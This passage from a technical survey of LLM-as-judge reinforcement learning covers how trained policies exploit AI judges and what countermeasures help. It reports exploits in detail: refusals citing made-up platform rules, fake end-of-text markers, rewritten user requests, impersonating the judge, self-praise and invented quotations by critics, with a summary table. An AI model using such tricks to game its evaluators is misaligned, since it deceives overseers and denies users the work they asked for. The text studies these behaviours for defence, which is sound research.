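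The table shows five judges with the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters and answered 33% of the test questions correctly before training.

| Judge | AUC before | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate late in training | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.449 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.265 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.161 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
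| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were harder to exploit, and the policy trained with the largest one kept its accuracy. But size is a poor guide when comparing judges from different families, since the OLMo judge ended slightly worse than a Qwen judge less than half its size.

Wang also compared two combinations of policy and judge, chosen in advance. The 0.5B policy fooled its 3B judge after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the 1.5B policy and its 7B judge. If distance between policy and judge mattered most, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long, because its policy was further behind it in both parameters and skill. A second pair of combinations showed the same pattern.

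Across the 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69), but this sample is too small to separate the effect of a judge's strength from that of its distance to the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies that have become clearly more capable than their judges.

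Even the best judge mainly prevented damage. No combination raised average test accuracy by more than 0.04. When Wang rewarded the 1.5B policy with the answer key instead, its accuracy rose by 0.054, so that policy could have learned more from a better reward. (The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with the key.)

A developer comparing judges can start with each judge's AUC on the policy's own answers, which takes little work to measure. In a blind test, AUC correctly ranked three new judges by how deeply the policy would fool them, although a random ranking would be right one time in six.

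### Larger judges for creative writing

Stories have no answer key, so Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a 32-billion-parameter reference judge in place of human readers. They trained it on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to decide which story readers preferred, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. This judge then labeled story pairs to train smaller judges.

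The smaller judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the policies 0.6 to 8 billion. Training used online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and the judge picks the winner. The reference judge rated the results on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess.

Ratings kept improving as the judge grew larger than the policy. A 4B policy reached a rating of 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. In a fit to these and similar runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. A larger judge may therefore be worth the extra training compute, since it isn't run after training ends, while a larger policy takes more compute every time someone uses it.

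Those figures are for judges that gave only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that wrote out their reasoning first, and at every size these agreed with the reference judge more often on human stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average difference over all eight was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three.

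Training a judge for longer did not always help either. A reasoning judge saved after 250 steps of its own training produced a better policy than one saved after 300 steps, even though the later judge had higher agreement (82.3% versus 79.2%).

These ratings are only as reliable as the reference judge, which was itself a verdict-only model from the same family. A different Qwen judge compared 80 pairs of stories and showed no clear preference, choosing the verdict-only side in 42. The ratings also did not reflect a loss of variety. In one combination, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

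### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, seemed at first to find the opposite. Their reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Verdict-only judges learned from the scores alone, while reasoning judges also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies on a broad mix of instructions.

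Policies exploited the verdict-only judges at every size. The training judge's scores climbed to nearly 9, while gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not help at any of the four strengths tested.

With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The researchers read the outputs and found that the policy had learned a trick.

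In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refuses, claiming that the platform forbids writing text. It then prints an end-of-response marker, adds a note that the response correctly refused, and makes up a rule that bans exactly what the user asked for. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, treated the rule as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

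The higher scores did not reflect better answers. The user got a false statement about the rules instead of an essay. A test with an answer key would have exposed the problem immediately, because the policy was not answering the question.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% on a set of harder, mostly technical prompts.

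A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2%, close to OpenAI's o3 on both sets. It inserted false end-of-text markers and rewrote the user's request to include requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own.

For the technical prompts, Arena-Hard has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two it was given. This resembles the commit-first rule but did not protect GPT-4.1, probably because the judge had already read the altered request and its verdict was still a matter of opinion. Warning the judge also failed. Liu and colleagues' prompt already included an instruction to look for text designed to win a high score, and several rewrites of the prompt aimed at this trick did not help gpt-oss-120b detect it.

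A judge's agreement with the reference before training did not predict whether policies would exploit it. A 14B verdict-only judge with a custom rubric for each prompt reached 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, slightly above the 8B reasoning judge's 89.3, but policies still exploited it in ways that gpt-oss-120b marked down. Policies also exploited reasoning judges trained without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, although at 4B their agreement was almost the same as that of judges trained with it (85.1 and 85.9). The amount of reasoning also mattered, since the judges that worked best by gpt-oss-120b's scores wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning and those that wrote about 43 did worst.

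Reasoning judges may have done worse in Raychev and colleagues' experiment because they learned only from final verdicts, like the ones that failed here. In both studies, the more successful judges also had the same format as the reference judge, which gave only a verdict in the study of stories and reasoned in the study of instructions. Part of their advantage may therefore come from resembling the reference judge.

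A stronger judge may also leave only the exploits that fool many judges. Wang's results hint at this, since wrong answers that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled the 3B and 7B judges partly fooled it. A developer who switches to a reasoning judge should therefore read a sample of the outputs rather than rely on another language model to confirm the gains.

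Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute to run. Liu and colleagues trained a policy for about 120 hours on four machines with eight GPUs each, and used four more machines to run its judge. Comparing answers in pairs took roughly six times as long as scoring them one at a time.

### Known answers on a few prompts

A small number of correct answers can make a judge much harder to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with the model as its own judge. The judge read the problem, the solution and the final answer, and was asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes".

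Unlike Zhou's policy in the main GSM8K experiment, this one could reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of a model trained with the answer key. But when the researchers kept training it, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. A panel of four judges did not prevent the collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts then put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for some of the training questions. With answers for 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable for the rest of the run. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

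They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few were enough. If a reassuring phrase raises the judge's probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward rises by ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.10. A judge that can see the correct answer might give 0.99 to a right answer and 0.01 to a wrong one, a difference in reward of ln(99), or about 4.6. One question with a known answer could then influence the policy nearly 50 times as strongly as one without.

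Standard GRPO would remove most of this advantage by rescaling the rewards within each group, but Rentschler and Roberts left out that step. This explanation is untested, but it is a reason not to assume that 1% would be enough with standard GRPO or with DPO, which uses only the order of the scores.

The method needs trusted answers to questions like those in training. The experiment used only GSM8K questions, so it does not show whether known answers in mathematics would make a judge of medical advice harder to exploit. Answers used this way also can't be part of a held-out truth check, so a developer with only a few hundred has to divide them between the two uses.

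A program that checks part of the output can provide a similar anchor. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model trained to predict how software will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print. Its reward combined a judge's rubric scores with a program's pass-or-fail checks, at a ratio of 9 to 1. The team credits these checks with limiting exploitation of the judge.

### A critic that argues against each answer

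In debate training, one model answers a question and another argues against the answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights.

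The same policy acts as both solver and critic. It writes a solution, then reads it and writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge reads the solution and critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The baseline has no critic, so the judge sees only the solution.

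Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as training goes on. In the symbols used earlier for the judge–truth gap, the coefficient is:

$$
\text{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-a)}{A\,(1-A)}}
$$

A judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no correlation with the truth. The MCC reveals problems that accuracy can hide. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts all of them along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.40.

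The policy's accuracy on new questions peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the paper overstates its certainty by treating several answers to the same question as independent.

After accuracy peaked, it and the judge's MCC both fell without a critic, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the MCC remained stable for much longer. This stability is the more useful result because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

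Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words. The judge's MCC held up worst with no critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also reply to the critique. With that reply, the policy's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with a single critique.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to exploitation unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

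Instructing the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Some critics had a prompt to confirm correct solutions, and others had a prompt to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both looked for faults in the same way, because training rewarded only votes against the solver.

Debate also slows training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Having the judge compare two solutions side by side required less compute, but it led to faster exploitation than the baseline.

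Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. They say a key difference is that the policy in the Wells experiment had little left to learn on its easier set of problems. Neither experiment tested debate on questions without a definite answer.

### What the exploits look like

Even a judge that can see the right answer can still be exploited if it has to decide how similar two texts are. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. Another copy of the model scored how well each prediction matched the real line in meaning and content.

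The scores rose to about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy could reason first, and to about 1.4 when it could not. Human raters then chose between the predicted line and the real one. They chose the original model's line 36.5% of the time and never chose a line from either trained model.

The table collects the exploits from these experiments.

| Exploit | What the policy writes | Judge that rewarded it |
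|---|---|---|
| Padding | Long replies with tangents and needless questions | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Reassurance | "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" | Qwen3-4B, judging itself |
| Repetition | The final answer many times over, or the last line of the conversation again | Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B |
| Several answers at once | Alternative replies in parentheses | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Self-praise | Claims that an operation succeeded, and key terms from the judge's own prompt | The rubric judge in *Qwen-AgentWorld* |
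| Impersonation | Comments in the voice of the judge or critic, such as "The judge is convinced" | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Blaming the question | A claim that the problem is flawed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Invented rules | A refusal based on a made-up policy | Qwen3-4B with reasoning, and gpt-oss-120b |
| Altered request | Extra requirements that the answer already meets | Qwen3-8B with reasoning, and GPT-4.1 |

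Some exploits are easy to spot by reading the outputs. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written verdicts also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, a warning sign that developers can see without knowing the correct answers.

Other exploits look like ordinary mistakes, so a filter for suspicious phrases would miss them. One of Wang's policies correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted it. Among 220 answers that the judges wrongly accepted, 127 had a wrong plan, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem.

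Filters did not work well for Gandhi and colleagues either. The researchers blocked some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the policy learned new tricks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* changes what the judge sees and how it scores. A program extracts only the predicted output, so the judge never reads the policy's reasoning. Wherever the correct output is fixed, the judge must use exact matching, so praise there earns no reward.

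Exploits may also spread to new questions more easily than real skill. In their experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over from training questions to new ones better than rewards from the answer key did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable prompts could affect the policy's answers to many others.

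Gandhi and colleagues report that all the exploits their policy learned worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that they did not use for training because of its cost and rate limits. This is encouraging, but the policy learned those exploits by training against a 3B judge. Training against Opus 4.5 might have produced different ones, as training against reasoning judges did for Liu and colleagues.

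### The choices compared

The choices can be combined. A larger judge can also see some known answers, for example, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

| Choice | What it needs | What it prevented | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger or more accurate judge | More computing power during training, and labeled answers from the policy to measure AUC | Fast exploitation and loss of accuracy on GSM8K | Model families differ widely, and policies exploited verdict-only judges of every size |
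| A judge that reasons first | Computing power that can equal or exceed the policy's, and a stronger judge's reasoning to learn from | Exploits that the stronger judge would mark down | The policy learned a trick that fooled the stronger judge as well |
| Known answers on 1% to 10% of prompts | Trusted answers to similar questions | The late collapse in accuracy on GSM8K | No evidence yet for open-ended answers, and it uses up labels that a truth check needs |
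| Program checks alongside a rubric | Outputs that a program can check | Credit for self-praise where the correct output is fixed | Prose and advice that no program can check |
| A critic with a word limit | More training steps and careful balancing of the two roles | The fall in accuracy after the peak | The critic may exploit the judge, and the evidence is only from mathematics |

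## Training the judge together with the model

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy's answers diverge from those the judge was built to score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift as a key trigger of judge exploitation. A fixed judge also limits how much the policy can learn, because its scores stop being useful once it cannot tell the policy's answers apart. Both problems are reasons to update the judge as the policy changes.

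But updating a judge takes new labels. If the labels come from the judge's own scores, or from a policy that shares its weights, training can strengthen errors the judge and policy already share. For example, if both have wrongly learned that eggs cook faster at high altitude, training the judge on the answers it accepted only makes it more certain. According to the survey, a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can both end up relying on the same shortcuts. The survey also cites work by Wolf and colleagues, who found that repeatedly updating a reward model reduces exploitation only with certain methods of updating it and reusing earlier data.

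The designs below differ mainly in where the judge's new labels come from.

### A model that judges its own judgments

In ordinary self-rewarding training, the judge changes only as a side effect of training the model to write answers. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the judge directly in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. The same model wrote answers as the policy, scored them as the judge, and, as the "meta-judge", compared two of its own judgments of the same answer and chose the more accurate one.

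They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had built from Open Assistant. Each of the four rounds used 5,000 prompts. The policy wrote seven answers to each prompt, and the judge scored every answer 11 times with the five-point rubric from the original self-rewarding experiment. They chose the preferred and rejected answers by average score, favoring shorter answers when scores were close.

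The judge's own training pairs took more work:

1. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose 11 scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it.
2. The meta-judge read two of the 11 judgments, along with the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and chose the judgment that applied the rubric more accurately. It then did this again with the two judgments in the opposite order, because models often favor a text for its position.
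3. The researchers weighted the wins to offset that habit. If judgments in first position won 60% of the time, a win from first position counted 0.4 and a win from second position counted 0.6.
4. They turned the weighted wins into an Elo score for each judgment.
5. The judgment with the highest Elo score became the preferred one and the judgment with the lowest became the rejected one. The researchers dropped pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long.

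Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, so each prompt could need 110 comparisons. The Elo scores put all 11 judgments on one scale. If judgments m and n have scores ε_m and ε_n, the modeled probability that m wins is:

$$
P(m \text{ beats } n) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n}}
$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The researchers chose the scores that made the observed wins most probable.

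In the first two rounds, DPO trained the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments. The last two rounds used only pairs of answers. The comparison run used ordinary self-rewarding training with the same length rule but no training on judgments.

| Results from Wu and colleagues | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, with judge training | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
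| Length-controlled win rate, without it | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Agreement with human rankings, with judge training | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Agreement with human rankings, without it | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

The original Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 22.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, and this rose to 39.4% after round four. Most of this gain did not depend on training the judge, since the comparison run without judge training reached 35.5%. The two runs differed by only 0.6 points after round three and by about 4 points after round four. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, and the margins of error overlap.

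A GPT-4 judge decided the win rates by comparing answers without an answer key, so none of these results tests whether the answers are true. By its judgments, answers improved in 17 of 18 categories of AlpacaEval questions, including science and literature, but only slightly in mathematics.

### Scores that drift toward the maximum

The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. After one round of training, its choices mostly followed the scores and, when those were tied, the order of the judgments. It preferred the judgment with the higher score in 97.7% of comparisons, up from 63.0% in the first round. When the two scores were equal, it chose the judgment in first position 87.8% of the time, up from 47.8%.

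Whether the higher of two scores is more accurate depends on the answer being scored, so if a meta-judge picks the higher score almost every time, its choice cannot depend much on the answer.

We would expect this kind of growth from Shapira and colleagues' result on sycophancy. Judgments with high scores already tended to win, so training made high scores more common. The meta-judge shared the judge's weights, which may be why it also came to rate high scores as more accurate. Weighting the wins could not prevent this because it corrected only for position bias.

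Wu and colleagues had the judge score answers written by the original Llama model, and its average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Because the original model wrote the answers each time, the rise came from drift in the judge rather than from better writing.

The judge's agreement with human rankings fell in the first round, rose in the second and then returned to about where it had started. The test set has only 190 prompts, so changes of a point or two may be noise. Wu and colleagues think the gain faded because the policy's answers had become unlike the human-written answers in the test. It may also have faded because the judge received no training of its own in the last two rounds, while training the policy kept changing their shared weights.

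Training the judge slightly raised its agreement with GPT-4 on answers from the original Llama model. On 170 pairs with a clear GPT-4 preference, agreement rose from 51.5% to 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the judge instead chose the best and worst of seven answers, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of its choices after four rounds, almost the same as the 64.4% in the run without judge training.

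A generous judge can still rank answers correctly, so a rising average does no harm by itself. The harm comes from the maximum score. Here is an invented example with two answers to the egg question, one correct and one wrong, and a judge that gives whole-number scores 11 times and averages them:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early judge | Always 4 or 5, average about 4.6 | Always 3 or 4, average about 3.6 |
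| Later judge | 5 with 95% probability, otherwise 4 | 5 with 90% probability, otherwise 4 |

The early judge never scores the wrong answer higher. The later judge still gives the correct answer a higher expected average, 4.95 compared with 4.90, but it usually gives both answers a 5, so the order depends mostly on which one happens to receive more 4s. The correct answer scores higher 50% of the time, the wrong answer 18%, and the two tie 32% of the time. After the developer discards the ties, about one in four of the remaining pairs trains the policy toward the wrong answer, and DPO gives these pairs full weight.

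The judge in the experiment was told to give whole-number scores, but it gave scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, which Wu and colleagues say helped it separate answers. They still list the crowding of scores near 5 as a limitation, and suggest scoring several aspects of each answer or comparing answers directly.

### Discounting labels when versions of the judge disagree

If some preference labels are close to random, a developer can try to identify them and trust them less. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) has the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers. When two answers are equally good, small changes in the weights can reverse their order, so disagreement between the two models suggests a noisy label.

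The judge's reward for an answer was the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the initial model. The judge used this reward instead of a rubric because models with about 7 billion parameters did poorly with a judging prompt. The reward favors whatever earlier training has already made more probable, so further training tends to reinforce the model's existing behavior.

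The model wrote five answers to each prompt, which make ten pairs. If both versions put eight of those pairs in the same order, their agreement is 0.8. The researchers averaged this figure over all prompts to get a single number for the round, C, and used it in the loss:

$$
L = C \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1 - C) \cdot L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)
$$

The second term trains on the same pair with the labels reversed. For each pair, the loss is lowest when the policy's modeled probability that the winner beats the loser equals C. When C is 0.5, the policy learns no preference, and when C is 1, the loss is ordinary DPO.

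Because C is an average, the method applies the same discount to every pair, whether the two versions agree or disagree on it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks with known answers, covering science questions, social reasoning and school mathematics. The table shows the average accuracy after two rounds of preference training:

| Source of the labels | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
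| None (before preference training) | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| The model itself, no discount | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| The model itself, fixed discount chosen by the researchers | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| The model itself, discount from agreement (CREAM) | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| An external reward model plus the benchmarks' training labels | 82.1% | 59.4% |

For Llama-2, the agreement-based discount prevented a loss of about nine points, but a fixed discount did nearly as well, so the benefit seems to have come mostly from trusting all the labels less. For Llama-3, measuring agreement did help, and the result outperformed the version with outside labels. This difference is roughly what we should expect if a discount can only preserve knowledge the judge already has. Llama-2 needed better labels, and outside evidence raised its accuracy by ten points.

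Agreement between versions also rose much faster than accuracy. It was 0.73 between the models before and after the first round of preference training and 0.92 between the next pair. The models ranked at most about 70% of pairs correctly, both on a public test of reward models and on the researchers' own preference data.

Suppose both figures held for the same set of pairs and each version was wrong on 30% of them. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). To agree on 92%, they must both be wrong on the same 26%, so almost all their errors are shared. Discounting labels based on agreement reduces random noise, but here it would leave most of the wrong labels at nearly full strength.

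### Labels that come from how an answer was made

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained the judge on pairs whose order did not depend on any judge's scores. In its training loop, a Challenger model writes tasks, a Solver model answers them, and a Judge model scores each answer. The Challenger gets more reward when the Solver's scores are low, with a penalty for repeating itself. The Solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, which leaves out tasks where every answer scores near the maximum.

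The Judge learns from two kinds of pairs:

- The Solver's answer is preferred to the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer tasks.
- An answer assembled from solved subtasks is preferred to the Solver's answer in one attempt, because the subtasks should be easier to get right.

These labels are assumptions about which answer is usually better. The researchers checked them by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair, without using its verdicts in training. In the first round, Claude picked the Solver's answer over the Challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons, but it picked the assembled answer in only 21.1%. Since the Judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of its labels in that round matched Claude's verdicts. From round four onward, Claude picked the assembled answer more than half the time, and later 70%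 to 80% of the time. The Solver's win rate against the Challenger fell to about 66%.

The early errors did little visible damage, perhaps because each round gave the Judge only eight training steps. The Judge was also capable from the start, as a Skywork reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data. "Zero data" in the paper's full title means that the loop uses no outside prompts or labels, so this earlier training is the main outside evidence in the loop.

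With Qwen3-4B-Base as Challenger and Solver, results improved through all ten rounds. Chu and colleagues also ran two earlier methods, which both peaked at round two and then declined. R-Zero treats the policy's most frequent answer as correct, and G-Zero builds preference pairs from the Challenger's hints without using a judge. The comparison with a frozen Judge is more informative, because it changes only one part of the method:

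| Average score, Qwen3-4B-Base | Untrained | 8B Judge, frozen | 8B Judge, updated | 3B Judge, frozen | 3B Judge, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 benchmarks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| 3 open-ended benchmarks, graded by a model | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 22.3 |

The run with the frozen 8B Judge kept pace with the updated one for three rounds and then leveled off. This supports the case for updating a judge, but most of the improvement came without updating. On the checkable benchmarks, updating added 1.7 points with the 8B Judge and 0.6 with the 3B one. It added more on the open-ended benchmarks, where another language model graded the answers. The method did much less for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had instruction training, raising its score on the checkable benchmarks from 44.1 to 46.0.

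The benchmarks with checkable answers test correctness, mostly in mathematics and reasoning. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 6.7% to 15.8%. But these benchmarks do not measure how often the Judge accepted false statements in the open-ended answers that made up most of the training.

The best evidence on this is indirect. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, includes hard pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. The Judge's accuracy on these rose from 85.1% to 89.9% over the ten rounds. On easy pairs, where the better answer is more elaborate, it fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. The updates therefore seem to have made the Judge less dependent on elaborate style, the opposite of what happened to the meta-judge.

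### A trained rubric writer with a frozen judge

Another option is to update the judge's instructions and leave its weights alone. In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B writes both the answers and a separate rubric for each prompt. A frozen judge with only 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers against the rubric. Training alternates between 50 steps on writing answers and 50 steps on writing rubrics.

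A rubric earns reward when it helps the judge give a preferred answer a higher score than a rejected one. If J₊ and J₋ are the judge's scores for the two answers, between 0 and 1, the reward is:

$$
R = 0.7\,(J_{+} - J_{-}) + 0.3\,F
$$

F is 1 if the rubric is in a format the judge can read and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues make the preferred and rejected answers in several ways. They mainly pair a new answer with one the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and assume the new answer is better.

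That assumption is risky because it holds only while training is going well. Suppose the policy learns to refuse requests by inventing a rule, as one did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Only the new answers would contain this trick, so a rubric that favored it would earn more reward for ranking them above the old ones. Freezing the judge would not help much, because the rubric determines what the judge looks for.

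The rubrics did become more specific with training, which should help the judge reward correct answers. The share of criteria containing an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a problem about a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, for example, the rubric included the maximum area, 144. The model writes the rubric without seeing the answer that the judge will score, so this works much like commit-first judging. It also has the same weakness, because the same model writes both the rubric and the answers and can make the same error in both.

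Li and colleagues tested the policy on 12 benchmarks, most of which have known answers or programs that check the output. It averaged 69.3%, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B and 66.7% for one trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it gave at most 68.3%, so training the two together added about one point.

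The whole advantage over untrained rubrics came from two programming benchmarks, where scores were 12.5 and 10.1 points higher. The total across the other ten benchmarks was slightly lower. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the policy scored 30.5% with trained rubrics and 31.7% with untrained ones. These results provide no evidence that training the rubric writer made factual answers more truthful.

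Training against a fixed reward model from the Skywork series produced the weakest policy in the comparison, at 59.7%. That reward model was far better than the trained rubrics at choosing the preferred answer on a public test (86.4% compared with 46.0%). In J-Zero, training against a frozen judge from the same series still produced large gains. One likely reason for the difference is that J-Zero started from a model with no instruction training, which had much more to learn before exploiting the judge became the easier way to raise its score.

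### Critics tied to checkable results

If a critic learns from checkable results, neither it nor the policy can avoid correction through persuasion. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) describes such a critic for models that build web pages. A browser runs each page and records which of the user's requirements it meets. These results are used only to calculate the critic's reward. The critic reads only the requirements and the source code, so it has to learn to predict failures from the code.

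Part of that reward depends on how well the critic separates met requirements from unmet ones. The measure is balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight. If t is the share of met requirements that the critic marks as met, and f is the share of unmet requirements that it also marks as met, then:

$$
\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2}
$$

A critic that approves everything has t and f both equal to 1 and scores 0.5, no better than guessing. The critic therefore gains nothing by raising every verdict, unlike in Meta-Rewarding, where judgments with higher scores kept winning. The critic's reward also depends on whether its advice leads to pages that work better in the browser. This part of the reward is based on several revisions, so one lucky revision matters less.

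*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) connects the critic to outside results more directly. Its critic advises an agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps. The critic receives the official score for each attempt, with instructions to base its advice strictly on that score. This should keep it from praising a failed attempt, but the critic then needs the score and does not have to learn to detect failure without it.

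Neither approach works directly for essays or advice, which have no official score. For these tasks, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tests several rewards for a critic, all from another judge. In one version, the judge compares the policy's original answer with its revision and gives the critic 1 point if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The judge does not see the critique, so the critique cannot persuade it directly. But a critique that leads the policy to make a false answer more convincing could still earn the full point.

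## Stopping answers from growing longer each round

Judges often give longer answers slightly higher scores. Over several rounds of training, that preference can turn a short reply into pages of repetition, so Wu and colleagues favored shorter answers when the scores were close. Developers can now control length fairly reliably, but short answers can be just as wrong, and a length penalty can even make answers less accurate.

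### How a slight preference compounds

When longer answers win more often, DPO teaches the policy to write longer ones. The policy then writes longer answers for the next round's pairs, and the judge again tends to pick the longer answer in each.

If answers average 1,000 characters and each round makes them 40% longer, they reach 1,960 characters after two rounds and 2,744 after three, even though the judge's preference for longer answers never changes. The reference model does little to limit this growth, because each round usually resets it to the latest policy. In the first self-rewarding run, answers grew to 2.3 times their original length in two rounds.

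Researchers first studied the growth in answer length within a single round of training. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models fitted to three sets of preferences. On one set, which covered long answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On technical questions, 53% remained, so length did not explain all of the gain.

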